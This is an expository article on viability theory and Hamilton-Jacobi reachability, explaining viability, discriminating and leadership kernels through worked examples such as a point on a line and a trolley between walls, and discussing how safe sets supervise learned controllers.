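# Viability kernels, discriminating kernels and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

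## What do viability theory and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability both compute?

Viability theory and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability both compute the set of starting states from which a controller can keep a system within its limits forever. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop viability theory in the 1970s, with economies and living populations in mind. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grew out of the pursuit games that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied in the early 1950s. Engineers now apply both to aircraft, cars and robots, where the limit may be a stalling speed or the edge of a road.

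Viability theory and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability describe a system in the same terms. The *state* x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The *control* u is what a pilot, driver or program may choose at each moment, within bounds. The *disturbance* d covers whatever the controlling side does not choose, such as wind, another vehicle or model error. The law of motion x' = f(x, u, d) gives x', the rate of change of the state over time. The *constraint set* K is the closed set of states in which the system must remain. A function h describes K, with h(x) ≤ 0 exactly when x lies in K, though many authors use the opposite sign.

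Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) are among those who do, in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. Their running example is a small car driving round a race track. The car's state has five components: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The controls are acceleration, limited to 1 m/s² in either direction, and angular acceleration. K contains the states in which the car is on the track, its speed is between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, and its turn rate is within set bounds.

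Some states in K lead to failure no matter how the car is driven, so K itself is not the answer to the question. Suppose the car is twenty centimetres from the barrier and heading straight at it at top speed. Its state lies in K because it is on the track and breaks no limit, but it needs more than a metre to slow to a crawl and cannot turn in time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some safe states inevitably lead to failure, where "safe" means only that the system has not failed yet.

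The set that both theories compute leaves such states out. Without a disturbance it is the *viability kernel*:

Viab(K) = { x₀ in K : some control signal u(·) keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0 }.

A trajectory that stays in K forever also never leaves the kernel, because every state along it is the start of a trajectory that stays in K. The kernel is therefore the largest subset of K in which the control can keep the state forever. When a disturbance works against the control, the corresponding set is the *discriminating kernel*. In *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability*, Mitchell (2015) regards it as a robust version of the viability kernel.

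According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), the viability kernel of viability theory is the same set as the maximal controlled invariant set of control engineering and the winning region of a safety game. Hamilton-Jacobi papers often use the complement instead, the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) identifies this complement with the "backward reachable tube" of the unsafe set, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls it the unviability kernel. "Tube" means that failure at any time within the horizon counts, whereas a backward reachable *set*, in the strict sense, contains the states that end up in the target at one particular time.

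### An example on a line

One state variable is enough to see all of this. A point moves on a line according to

x' = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1/2 and K = [-1, 1].

Without control, the point moves away from 0, faster the further out it is. The control can oppose this motion with a strength of at most one half. In this example, h(x) = |x| - 1.

At x = 0.3, the control u = -0.3 cancels the drift and the point stands still. Setting u = -x does the same at every x between -1/2 and 1/2, so the control can hold the point at any of those states forever.

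At x = 0.6 it no longer works. The strongest push to the left, u = -1/2, still leaves a velocity of 0.1 to the right. The point drifts outwards, and further out the push is even less adequate. Under this best effort the position is

x(t) = 1/2 + (x₀ - 1/2)eᵗ,

which from 0.6 reaches the edge of K when eᵗ = 5, after about 1.6 units of time. Any weaker push gets it there sooner. The argument on the left is the mirror image, so the viability kernel is exactly [-1/2, 1/2], half the length of K.

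A point that is bound to leave K can take a while to do so. It needs about 3.9 units of time from 0.51 and about 6.2 from 0.501. A simulation lasting three units of time would show nothing wrong at either state, even though no control can keep the point in K forever, so a finite simulation can't establish that a state is safe for all time.

The set of usable controls also varies across the kernel. At x = 0 any permitted u works for the moment, since it can be corrected later, but at x = 1/2 only u = -1/2 keeps the state in the kernel.

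### Where the two theories come from

Aubin's starting point was a complaint about optimal control, the theory of steering a system so as to minimise a cost. It presupposes a decision maker, some information about the future, and a choice made once and for all at the start, as Aubin wrote in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982). Economies and evolving species offer none of these. In the words of Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, such systems appear to have "neither aims nor targets nor desire to optimize some criterion". They only have to stay alive, which means staying within their constraints. Aubin therefore dropped the cost, and with it the assumption that the state fixes a single velocity. A *differential inclusion* x' ∈ F(x) gives each state a whole set F(x) of possible velocities. A control system fits this form once F(x)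 collects the velocities that all permitted controls produce; in the example on the line, F(x) is the interval [x - 1/2, x + 1/2], and u has vanished from the notation. The founding theorem extends a result that Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942, and it settles whether a set can hold the system from the velocities available at its boundary. One early application was to prices. If consumers may not spend more than they earn, some path of prices keeps their total consumption within the scarce goods available. By the time of Aubin's book *Viability Theory* (1991), the kernel had a chapter largely to itself, as the largest closed viability domain inside a closed set. (A *viability domain* is a closed set from each point of which some control keeps the state in the set for ever. In his 1982 paper Aubin used the same phrase for K itself.)

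The other theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, grew out of work on missiles. In 1948 Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, his colleagues were debating how a missile should chase an aircraft, and Isaacs saw that they couldn't answer the question without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. His 1951 report *Games of Pursuit* includes a driver who tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. A journal rejected the work, and Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers until his book of 1965, as Breitner recounts in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. Isaacs distinguished the *game of kind*, which is only about whether capture happens, from the *game of degree*, in which the players compete over a number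 such as the time until capture. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability turns safety, a game of kind, into a game of degree, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain for newcomers in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. The analyst scores each trajectory by its worst value of h, then solves a partial differential equation for the score that results from best play on both sides. That score is the value function V, and its sign separates the safe states from the others. For decades the equation itself was a difficulty, because V often has kinks where it has no derivative. There were several definitions of a game's value, and Bernhard (2015) writes in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that their equivalence remained an issue until Crandall and Lions introduced a generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution, in 1983. Evans and Souganidis applied it to differential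 games a year later.

Viability theory works with sets, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works with a function whose level set is the answer. The two have long been connected. Aubin's 1991 book has a chapter on differential games that includes a version of Isaacs's equation, and Bernhard credits Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre with a numerical method for such games that builds on viability theory and requires less smoothness of the data than competing methods. The two descriptions agree only under certain conditions, some of which specialists have overlooked. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that a standard theorem for obtaining the safe set from the value function lacks a convexity condition that it needs.

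### Too large is worse than too small

On the line, a little algebra gives the kernel. For most systems nobody can write it down, and *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) describes exact computation as extremely difficult, if not impossible, in general. Programs return an approximation, and whether it includes states outside the kernel or omits states inside it matters more than the size of the error.

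An *outer approximation*, such as [-0.6, 0.6] in the example, contains the true kernel. An operator who trusts it will let the point drift to 0.55, from which no control can prevent failure. An *inner approximation*, such as [-0.4, 0.4], lies inside the true kernel. An operator who trusts it loses some performance by turning back earlier than necessary and refusing to start from 0.45, which is safe. For an aircraft whose K is the range of speeds and angles at which it can fly without stalling, trusting an outer approximation may end in a stall, while trusting an inner one may lead to a needlessly gentle manoeuvre.

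An outer approximation, which is guaranteed to contain the kernel, can prove that a state is unsafe. If 0.7 lies outside it, no control can keep the system safe from there, so there is no need to search for one. Only an inner approximation can certify that a state is safe, which is why Mitchell writes that safety analysis generally requires an underapproximation.

A computed set can also be neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The interval [-0.4, 0.6], for example, omits some safe states and includes some lost ones. This is common in practice. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, note that the usual grid methods of both theories have guarantees only in the limit, as the grid spacing goes to zero. On any actual grid the result may err in both directions, so it may label unsafe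 states as safe. High accuracy does not provide a guarantee. In a comparison of three families of algorithms, Mitchell rated the one that solves the partial differential equation "excellent" for accuracy but gave it no mark for guaranteeing an inner approximation. An alternative that represents sets by ellipsoids was rated only "fair" for accuracy but had that guarantee.

From here on, a *sound* safe set is an inner approximation, meaning that every state in it belongs to the kernel. Others use the term more loosely. Tabbara and colleagues, for example, also apply it to over-approximations of the backward reachable set, which contains the unsafe states. The states outside such an over-approximation form an inner approximation of the safe set, so the two usages agree.

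Soundness alone does not make a set useful. The empty set is sound for every system, so the size of a sound set matters too. A set of safe starting points may also not be a set that the control can keep the state in. For example, the states in which the race car heads due east along one straight may all lie in the kernel, but the car is not allowed to stop, so it must eventually leave those states by turning or running out of road. A supervisor that checks at every step whether the state is still in its approved set needs a set that the control can keep the state in.

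### Three places where learning enters

The discussion so far assumes that the law of motion is known and that the control can be chosen freely. With machine learning, either assumption can fail. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats learning dynamics models separately from learning policies. A safe set can also be used to supervise a controller that is still learning.

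The first case is a *fixed neural policy*, where a trained neural network computes u from x. The relevant set then contains the states from which this particular policy stays in K. It always lies inside the kernel and may be far smaller. On the line, a policy that always returns u = 0 stays in K only from x = 0, because the point moves away from 0 when it starts anywhere else. A policy that returns -2x, cut off at ±1/2, stays in K from every state in [-1/2, 1/2]. Both are permitted controllers for the same system, so the kernel alone does not distinguish them. Training does not by itself guarantee that a policy stays in K. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

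With a *learned model*, the uncertainty is in f, because an engineer estimates the law of motion from data and computes a safe set for the estimate. Suppose the data suggest x' = 0.8x + u when the truth is x' = x + u. The exact kernel of the estimated system is [-0.625, 0.625], which is too large for the real system, and computing it more accurately would not fix that. If the data had suggested x' = 1.25x + u, the kernel would have been [-0.4, 0.4], which is sound for the real system, but only by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) deals with a learned neural network model and restricts operation to a "certain set" that grows as data come in.

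The third case is a *learning controller under supervision*, where the controller changes while it acts and a safe set determines which of its actions are allowed. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), a car learns to race by reinforcement learning while a supervisor uses a precomputed kernel of safe states. In the line example, a supervisor with the true kernel can let the learner act freely at 0.2 but must apply u = -1/2 at the right-hand edge. If it uses the outer set [-0.6, 0.6] instead, it will not intervene until 0.6, when no available control can keep the system safe. With an inner set, it intervenes earlier and the learner has less room to explore. The supervisor may also be learned, as in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, where the learned filter does not necessarily keep every policy in the kernel.

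## What is a viability kernel and how can one be recognised?

On the line, the kernel [-1/2, 1/2] came from a formula for x(t). Without such a formula, the definition of the kernel is hard to apply because it refers to every control signal over infinite time. The viability theorem gives a condition on velocities instead. Roughly, the state can stay in a closed set forever, from any starting point in it, exactly when each point of the set has a permitted velocity that does not lead out of the set.

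### Directions that do not lead out

A control may switch abruptly, so the velocity in the differential inclusion x' ∈ F(x) may jump. A solution is therefore an absolutely continuous function x(t) whose derivative lies in F(x(t)) at almost every time. Absolutely continuous means that the function has a derivative at almost every time and is the integral of that derivative.

If the boundary of a set is smooth, it is clear which directions lead out. Safe sets often have corners, and for these Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi independently found a suitable definition in the early 1930s. Let D be a closed set and x a point of D. The *contingent cone* to D at x is

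T_D(x) = { w : lim inf dist(x + hw, D)/h = 0 as h → 0+ }.

A direction w belongs to the cone if arbitrarily small steps along w end at a distance from D that is negligible compared with the length of the step. At an interior point, every direction belongs to the cone. At the right-hand end of [-1, 1] the cone is w ≤ 0, and at the corner of a square it is a quarter-plane. A step of length h along the tangent to a disc leaves the disc, but its distance from the disc grows only like h², so the tangent direction is also in the cone.

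### The viability theorem

Nagumo's theorem of 1942 covers systems with a single velocity at each state. It then dropped out of sight, and others rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years, as Aubin recounts in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (1999). The version for differential inclusions is due to Haddad, and Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, build on it. Under assumptions discussed below,

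a closed set D is a viability domain if and only if F(x) ∩ T_D(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in D.

(Many authors define a viability domain by this tangency condition and then prove that the control can keep the state there. Under the theorem's assumptions both definitions pick out the same closed sets.)

On the line, at the right-hand end of [-1/2, 1/2], the available velocities are [0, 1] and the cone is w ≤ 0. Both contain 0, so the interval passes the test there and, by symmetry, at the left-hand end. At the right-hand end of [-0.6, 0.6], the available velocities are [0.1, 1.1], which all point outward, so that interval fails the test.

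One half of the proof starts with a trajectory from x that stays in D. Its average velocity over a short time h is (x(h) - x)/h, and as h shrinks, these averages have a limit point in both F(x) and the cone. For the other half, Aubin approximates a trajectory by short straight steps, as in Euler's method, but moves to the nearest point of D after each step. The tangency condition makes these corrections small compared with the steps, so the velocities along the resulting polygonal path are almost permitted. As the steps shrink, some sequence of these paths converges to a true trajectory in D.

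### What the assumptions are for

The theorem requires F to be upper semicontinuous, to have linear growth, and to give a convex and compact set of velocities at each point. Upper semicontinuity means the velocities available near x are close to velocities available at x. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members, and in finite dimensions it is compact if it is closed and bounded.

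A small example shows why the first two assumptions matter. Let K = [-1, 1], with velocity -1 to the right of 0 and +1 to the left. The velocities at 0 itself are still open:

- With F(0) = {-1}, F is not upper semicontinuous, because the velocity +1 just to the left of 0 is nowhere near F(0).
- With F(0) = {-1, +1}, F is upper semicontinuous, but F(0) is not convex.
- With F(0) = [-1, 1], F has both properties.

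The tangency condition holds throughout K in every case, but a solution can start at 0 only if F(0) = [-1, 1], in which case it stays there. For the other choices of F(0), a solution cannot stay at 0, and moving away would require a velocity that is not available on that side. The version with F(0) = {-1, +1} comes from Aubin (1991), *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, who regards convexity as the only truly restrictive assumption. Convexity is needed because the polygons in the proof may zigzag, and their limit then moves at an average of the velocities used. The velocity sets are convex for a motor whose force varies continuously and enters the law of motion linearly, but not for a heater that can only be on or off. Compactness keeps the speeds bounded near each state, so that the polygons have a limit.

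Linear growth means that, for some constant c, no velocity in F(x) exceeds c(1 + ‖x‖) at any x. This prevents the state from going to infinity in finite time. The equation x' = x² violates the condition. It passes the tangency test on [0, ∞), but its solution from x = 1 is 1/(1 - t), which exists only until t = 1. The growth condition is unnecessary if the set tested is bounded.

### The same test with normals

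It is often easier to test the directions that point out of a set. Take a point y outside D and let x be a nearest point of D to it. The vector y - x, or any positive multiple of it, is a *proximal normal* to D at x. Under the same assumptions, D is a viability domain if and only if

min over u of ⟨n, f(x, u)⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in D and every proximal normal n at x.

The inner product ⟨n, f(x, u)⟩ is positive when the velocity has an outward component along n. Wolenski (2014) presents this test alongside the tangential one in *Another look at strong invariance*. If the boundary is a smooth level set of a function h with non-zero gradient, n is a multiple of that gradient, and one inequality per boundary point is enough. The same minimum over u also appears in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

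At an outward corner, the normal test ensures that a single velocity respects both sides, even though different controls might satisfy the test for each side separately. This is because the test also applies to all the normals between those of the two sides. If no single velocity respected both sides, then, because the velocity set is convex, there would be an intermediate normal along which every velocity points outward, and the test would fail.

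### Why there is a largest viability domain

Now let D be Viab(K), the set of viable starting states defined earlier. The control can keep the state in D, and D contains every viability domain inside K. So to show that D is the largest closed viability domain in K, we only need to show that D is closed.

Suppose that states x₁, x₂, ... in D converge to x, and for each one choose a trajectory that starts there and stays in K. Linear growth gives the speeds of these trajectories a common bound over any finite period, so some subsequence converges uniformly on every such period. Upper semicontinuity and convexity make the limit a trajectory of the system, and it stays in K because K is closed. Hence x belongs to D. *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1992) states the resulting theorem for control systems: the kernel exists, though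 it may be empty, and is exactly the set of viable starting states.

The argument fails without convexity. Let x' be either -1 or +1, let y' = x², and let K be the rectangle |x| ≤ 1, -1 ≤ y ≤ 0. From x = 0 and any y strictly between -1 and 0, the control can swing x back and forth across 0, with swings of size c/k for k = 1, 2, .... The total time is then infinite, but the total rise in y is finite and can be made as small as one likes by choosing c small. All these states are therefore viable, but their limit (0, 0) is not, because x cannot stay at 0 and y becomes positive at once. If x' may take any value in [-1, 1], x can stay at 0 and (0, 0) is viable.

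Even in the simple line example, the kernel is empty when K = [0.6, 1], because every velocity is at least 0.1 and so every trajectory leaves K.

A closed subset of K that passes the tangency test lies in the kernel, and it is a sound safe set because the control can keep the state inside it. It need not be the whole kernel, since on the line even {0} passes. To recognise the kernel itself, one must also show that every trajectory starting elsewhere in K eventually leaves K. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) splits this into two conditions. No trajectory may enter the candidate set from the rest of K while staying in K, and none may remain in the rest of K forever.

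### A trolley between two walls

A trolley on a straight track has position p and velocity v, and a motor sets its acceleration u:

p' = v, v' = u, |u| ≤ 1, K = { (p, v) : |p| ≤ 1 }.

K has walls at p = 1 and p = -1 but puts no limit on speed. It is not a viability domain, because at the wall p = 1 with v > 0, the velocity (v, u) points out of K for every permitted u.

To find the kernel, suppose that the trolley is moving right, so v > 0. Full braking, u = -1, stops it after v units of time and v²/2 units of distance. No other control keeps it further left during that time, because the speed cannot fall faster than at rate 1. If p + v²/2 > 1, the trolley hits the wall under every control. If p + v²/2 ≤ 1, it can brake to a halt and stay there with u = 0. The mirror image covers leftward motion, so

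Viab(K) = { |p| ≤ 1, with p + v²/2 ≤ 1 if v ≥ 0 and p - v²/2 ≥ -1 if v ≤ 0 }.

From p = 0 and v = 1, for example, the trolley can stop halfway to the wall. At p = 0 and v = 1.5 it is still in K, but even under full braking it reaches the wall after one unit of time, still moving at speed 0.5.

The normal test confirms the result without any trajectories. The boundary of the kernel consists of two curved pieces and two pieces of wall.

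On the upper curve, p + v²/2 = 1 with v > 0, the outward normal is (1, v). Its inner product with the velocity (v, u) is

v + uv = v(1 + u).

The minimum of the product over u is 0, at u = -1, so the test holds with equality. For every other control the product is positive and the state crosses the curve outwards. No control makes the product negative, so no trajectory can cross back in. Aubin uses the term semi-permeability for this one-way property of the part of a kernel's boundary that lies inside K.

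On the right-hand wall, the kernel contains only states with -2 ≤ v ≤ 0. The normal is (1, 0), except at the corner where v = -2, and the inner product is v. This is never positive, whatever the motor does, because the trolley is either at rest or moving away from the wall.

At the corner (-1, 2) the trolley is at the left-hand wall and moving right at speed 2. A velocity (a, b) in the contingent cone must satisfy a ≥ 0, because of the wall, and a + 2b ≤ 0, because of the curve. The available velocities are (2, u), so only u = -1 satisfies both conditions. The trolley must brake along the whole track, and it comes to rest at the opposite wall. The same argument applies to the remaining boundary by symmetry.

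### When every control must work, or a target is in view

A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one control keeps the system in K. The *invariance kernel* is the set of states from which every control does so. For the trolley, the invariance kernel is empty, because constant acceleration to the right eventually carries the trolley through the wall from any starting state. For the system x' = -x + u with |u| ≤ 1/2 and K = [-1, 1], the invariance kernel is all of K, because the velocity at either end points inward for every allowed u. The invariance kernel is the relevant set when u is a disturbance rather than a choice.

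The normal test for invariance uses a maximum over u instead of a minimum, and the theorem needs stronger assumptions. Wolenski gives the example x' = sgn(x)√|x| with the set {0}. The only velocity at 0 is 0, so the set passes the maximum test, but the solution x(t) = t²/4 starts at 0 and leaves the set. A Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the velocity set can change with the state, rules this out. Viability does not need this condition because it requires only one solution that stays in the set, and here the constant solution x(t) = 0 does.

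The *capture basin* of a target C within K is the set of states from which some control reaches C in finite time without first leaving K. Suppose a buffer at the right-hand wall can safely stop a trolley arriving at speed 1 or less. With this target, the lost state p = 0, v = 1.5 lies in the capture basin, because full braking brings the trolley to the buffer at speed 0.5. For v ≥ 0 the basin is p + v²/2 ≤ 3/2, which extends beyond the viability kernel.

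A capture basin can also be smaller than the kernel. On the line, the control can bring the point to 0 from anywhere strictly between -1/2 and 1/2. From either endpoint, it can only hold the point in place, so the capture basin of {0} is the open interval, while the kernel includes the endpoints.

### Which controls remain available

Once the kernel D is known, the *regulation map* gives the controls that pass the tangency test at each state:

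R(x) = { u permitted at x : f(x, u) ∈ T_D(x) }.

Aubin and Frankowska state that a trajectory stays in D only if its control satisfies u(t) ∈ R(x(t)) at almost every time. In the interior of D, the contingent cone contains every direction, so R(x) contains every permitted control. The control can therefore be restricted only at the boundary, and only on part of it. For the trolley, R is {-1} on the upper curve and {+1} on the lower one, but it is the full interval [-1, 1] on the walls away from the two corners.

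A control that passes the test at a single instant may not keep the state in the kernel. When the trolley is at rest at the right-hand wall, at (1, 0), the state's velocity is (0, u), which is tangent to the kernel for every u. R therefore contains u = +1, but if the motor holds that control for even a short time, the trolley goes through the wall.

The set of available controls can also shrink suddenly. A trolley that starts at rest at the left-hand wall can accelerate at full power until it reaches p = 0, where its speed is √2. There it meets the upper curve, and the only control left is full braking. In Aubin and Frankowska's terms, the graph of the regulation map is not closed when inequalities define K, which makes it harder to extract a well-behaved feedback rule.

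They respond by limiting how fast the control itself may change, which makes u part of the state. Their example is a consumer whose consumption x of a scarce good follows x' = ax - u, where u ≥ 0 is the price and x must stay between 0 and b. With a = b = 1 and a price that can jump, the price can stay at zero until x reaches 1, when it must be at least 1. If the price can change by at most 1 per unit of time, waiting that long lets x exceed 1. A price that starts at zero must begin to rise by the time x reaches 1 - 1/e, about 0.63. If it then rises at full speed, x and u reach 1 together and can stay there. Maderner (1991), in *Regulation of Control Systems under Inequality Constraints*, also limits the control's rate of change to keep solutions from running into the boundary.

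## What changes when a disturbance works against the control?

When the law of motion x' = f(x, u, d) includes a disturbance d, the control u must be able to keep the state in a safe set even under the worst d. Mathematicians usually study this worst case as a game between two players. *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) calls them Victor and Ursule. Victor chooses u and wins if the state stays in K forever, and Ursule chooses d and wins if the state reaches the target, which is everything outside K. (In the paper, u is Ursule's control and v is Victor's.) If Victor can keep the state in a set whatever Ursule does, he can also keep it there in any wind that stays within the bounds on d.

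In such a game, the safe set also depends on what each player knows about the other's move.

### Who answers whom

A closed set D is a *discriminating domain* if, from every point of D and for every constant value of d, some control keeps the state in D. Cardaliaguet and colleagues characterise these sets by the normal test for viability with a maximum over d in front:

max over d of min over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in D and every proximal normal n at x.

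The operations follow the order of play, in which Ursule picks d and Victor then picks u knowing d. The *discriminating kernel* Disc(K) is the largest discriminating domain in K, and it may be empty. The theorem assumes that f is bounded and Lipschitz, and that for any fixed d, the velocities Victor can produce form a convex set.

If Victor has to move first, the test becomes

min over u of max over d of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in D and every proximal normal n at x.

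A closed set that passes this test is a leadership domain, and the largest one in K is the *leadership kernel*. Knowing Ursule's move before choosing his own can't hurt Victor, so the leadership kernel lies inside the discriminating kernel.

Both names go back to Aubin. In *Qualitative Differential Games* (1988), he distinguished discriminating controls, which a player matches to the opponent's control, from pure controls, which work against all the opponent's controls at once. In the chapter *Differential Games* of his 1991 book, he calls a player "leading" if that player can fix a suitable feedback rule in advance.

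The point on the line shows what a disturbance costs. Let

x' = x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1/2, |d| ≤ 0.2 and K = [-1, 1].

At the right-hand end of an interval [-a, a], Ursule's worst push is 0.2 and Victor's best reply is -0.5, so the test requires a + 0.2 - 0.5 ≤ 0, or a ≤ 0.3. From any x₀ > 0.3, Ursule can hold d = 0.2, and Victor's best effort then gives the position 0.3 + (x₀ - 0.3)eᵗ. From 0.4, the point leaves K after about 1.9 units of time. By symmetry, Disc(K) = [-0.3, 0.3], whereas the viability kernel without the disturbance was [-0.5, 0.5]. The leadership kernel is also [-0.3, 0.3], because u and d enter as separate terms and the order of the two operations doesn't change the sum. If Ursule could push with strength 0.5, only the state 0 would remain, and if she could push harder, the kernel would be empty.

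The definition mentions only constant disturbances, but it also covers the case where Ursule varies d as she likes. This is because it requires the state to stay in D, which is a stronger condition than staying in K. Whenever she switches to a new value, the state is still in D, and Victor can start afresh from there.

A disturbance that varies over time can drive a mass on a spring out of K even when no constant disturbance can. Let p' = v and v' = -dp, where Ursule sets the stiffness d between 1 and 4, Victor has no control, and K is the set where |p| ≤ 1. For any constant stiffness, the mass swings with a fixed amplitude, and if it starts with p² + v² ≤ 1, it stays in K forever. But Ursule can set d = 4 while the mass moves towards the centre and d = 1 while it moves away. A mass released from rest at p = 0.1 then passes the centre at speed 0.2 and swings out to 0.2 on the other side.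 The amplitude doubles with every half-swing, so the mass eventually leaves K, and the discriminating kernel contains only the state of rest at the centre.

### When the order of moves decides the outcome

On the line, it made no difference who moved first. In the next example it makes all the difference:

x' = (u - d)², with u and d in [-1, 1] and K = (-∞, 0].

If Victor sees d, he plays u = d and the point stands still. The discriminating kernel is therefore all of K.

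If Ursule sees u, she plays d = 1 when u is negative and d = -1 otherwise. The velocity is then at least 1, and Victor achieves that minimum by playing u = 0. From x = -5 the point reaches 0 within five units of time and then leaves K. Every non-empty closed subset of K has a rightmost point, where the leadership test fails in the same way, so the leadership kernel is empty.

Victor can lose this game even if Ursule doesn't know his choice of u. Suppose Ursule repeatedly tosses a coin to choose between d = -1 and d = 1, faster than Victor can react. The average of (u - d)² is then u² + 1, which is at least 1 whatever he does. The discriminating kernel is the right answer here only for a controller that measures d and reacts without delay.

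*Isaacs' condition* rules such cases out. It requires that, for every state x and every vector p,

max over d of min over u of ⟨p, f(x, u, d)⟩ = min over u of max over d of ⟨p, f(x, u, d)⟩.

The two normal tests are then identical, and so are the two kernels. Crück points out in *Target problems under state contraints for anisotropic affine dynamics* that the condition always holds when f(x, u, d) = f₀(x) + f₁(x)u + f₂(x)d. The inner product splits into a part that depends on u and a part that depends on d, so each player optimises one part independently. The condition also holds when d scales the force of Victor's motor, as in x' = du with |u| ≤ 1 and d between 0.8 and 1.2, because he pushes in the same direction whatever the scale. It fails for (u - d)² because his best u depends on d.

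The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the kernels to agree. For x' = (u - d)² - 4, the condition fails as before, but the velocity is never positive, so both kernels are all of K.

When a digital controller acts in steps, knowing the disturbance in advance can matter even if Isaacs' condition holds. Let x' = u + d with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |d| ≤ 0.2, and let K be the interval [-0.1, 0.1]. Isaacs' condition holds here, and in continuous time both kernels are K. Suppose instead that u and d each stay constant for one unit of time. If the controller receives d before setting u, it can set u = -d and keep the state where it is. Otherwise, the disturbance can shift the end position over a range of 0.4, twice the length of K, so the controller can't guarantee staying in K from any state. With steps of 0.1, the range is only 0.04, and the controller can again stay in K from any starting point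 in K without knowing d first.

Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, explain that the control is at less of a disadvantage in continuous time, because a controller that observes the state at every moment sees the effect of the disturbance as soon as it occurs and can respond arbitrarily fast. To be safe, they still give the advantage to the disturbance. They call the resulting set the discriminating kernel, although in this report's terminology it is closer to a leadership kernel. Their algorithm is for linear systems with an additive disturbance, which satisfy Isaacs' condition, so the two kernels coincide and the difference in naming doesn't affect the result. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses "discriminating" as this report does, to mean that the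 control knows the disturbance's current action, which it would not know with the leadership kernel.

An engineer has to ask which disturbances the controller can measure. In *Sub-Optimal Control in Presence of Unobservable Disturbances*, Quincampoix and Veliov allow for two kinds in the same system, one whose current value is available to the controller and one whose value never is. They also assume that the controller cannot measure the state directly, so it works with the set of states the system might be in.

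### What a strategy may use

The normal tests compare velocities at single points. To conclude that Victor can win a game that lasts forever, we must also define a strategy.

An obvious candidate is a feedback rule u(t, x), which depends on the time and the current state and is called a positional strategy in game theory. But good feedback rules often jump, and a differential equation with jumps may have no solution in the ordinary sense. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Differential games* gives this as the reason positional strategies need a special definition of the motion they produce.

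Allowing only continuous feedback creates a different problem, which *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) shows by an example. In a simplified version, the state consists of a position x and a clock, and x must satisfy |x| ≤ 1. Until time 1, Victor moves the point by x' = u with |u| ≤ 1. From then on he has no influence, and x' = x + d with |d| ≤ 1/2. Ursule, who chooses d, can then drive the point out from anywhere by pushing it away from 0, so the discriminating kernel is empty.

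But if Ursule has to announce at the start that she will play d = 1/2 throughout, Victor can start from x = 0 and move to x = -1/2 by time 1. There the drift and the push cancel, and the point stays there forever. If she announces any other signal, or any rule that depends continuously on the state, there is still at least one position at time 1 from which the point never leaves K, and Victor can reach it in time. He wins only because he knows what she will do later. In Cardaliaguet's smooth version of the game, there are states from which neither player can guarantee a win unless Victor has this foresight.

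A definition can allow such foresight unintentionally. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines the discriminating kernel by requiring that for every disturbance signal there is a control signal that keeps the state in K. Read literally, this definition lets the control depend on the whole disturbance signal, including its future. The resulting set can be too large to be sound: if the same definition covered infinite time, x = 0 in the simplified game would count as safe although the discriminating kernel is empty.

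A *non-anticipative strategy* avoids both problems. For Victor, it is a map β that assigns a control signal to every disturbance signal. If two disturbance signals agree up to time s, the control signals that β assigns to them must also agree up to time s. Victor can therefore use Ursule's past and present moves but not her future ones. In the (u - d)² game, the strategy that copies d is non-anticipative. A feedback law is a special case whenever it produces a well-defined motion.

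Few real controllers can implement such a map exactly. Crück notes that feedback of the form u(x, d), which uses the state and the current disturbance, can approximate the map numerically. *Representation results and error estimates for differential games* (2024) reports finding no general way to approximate non-anticipative strategies with neural networks.

With this definition, Disc(K) is Victor's *victory set*, the set of states from which he can win, provided that Isaacs' condition holds, Victor's set of controls is convex, and the law of motion is affine in his control. Under these assumptions, Cardaliaguet (1994) proves in *A Differential Game with one Target and Two Players* that a closed set D is a discriminating domain if and only if, from every point of D, Victor has a non-anticipative strategy that keeps the state in D against every disturbance signal. The result for Disc(K) follows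 from this equivalence.

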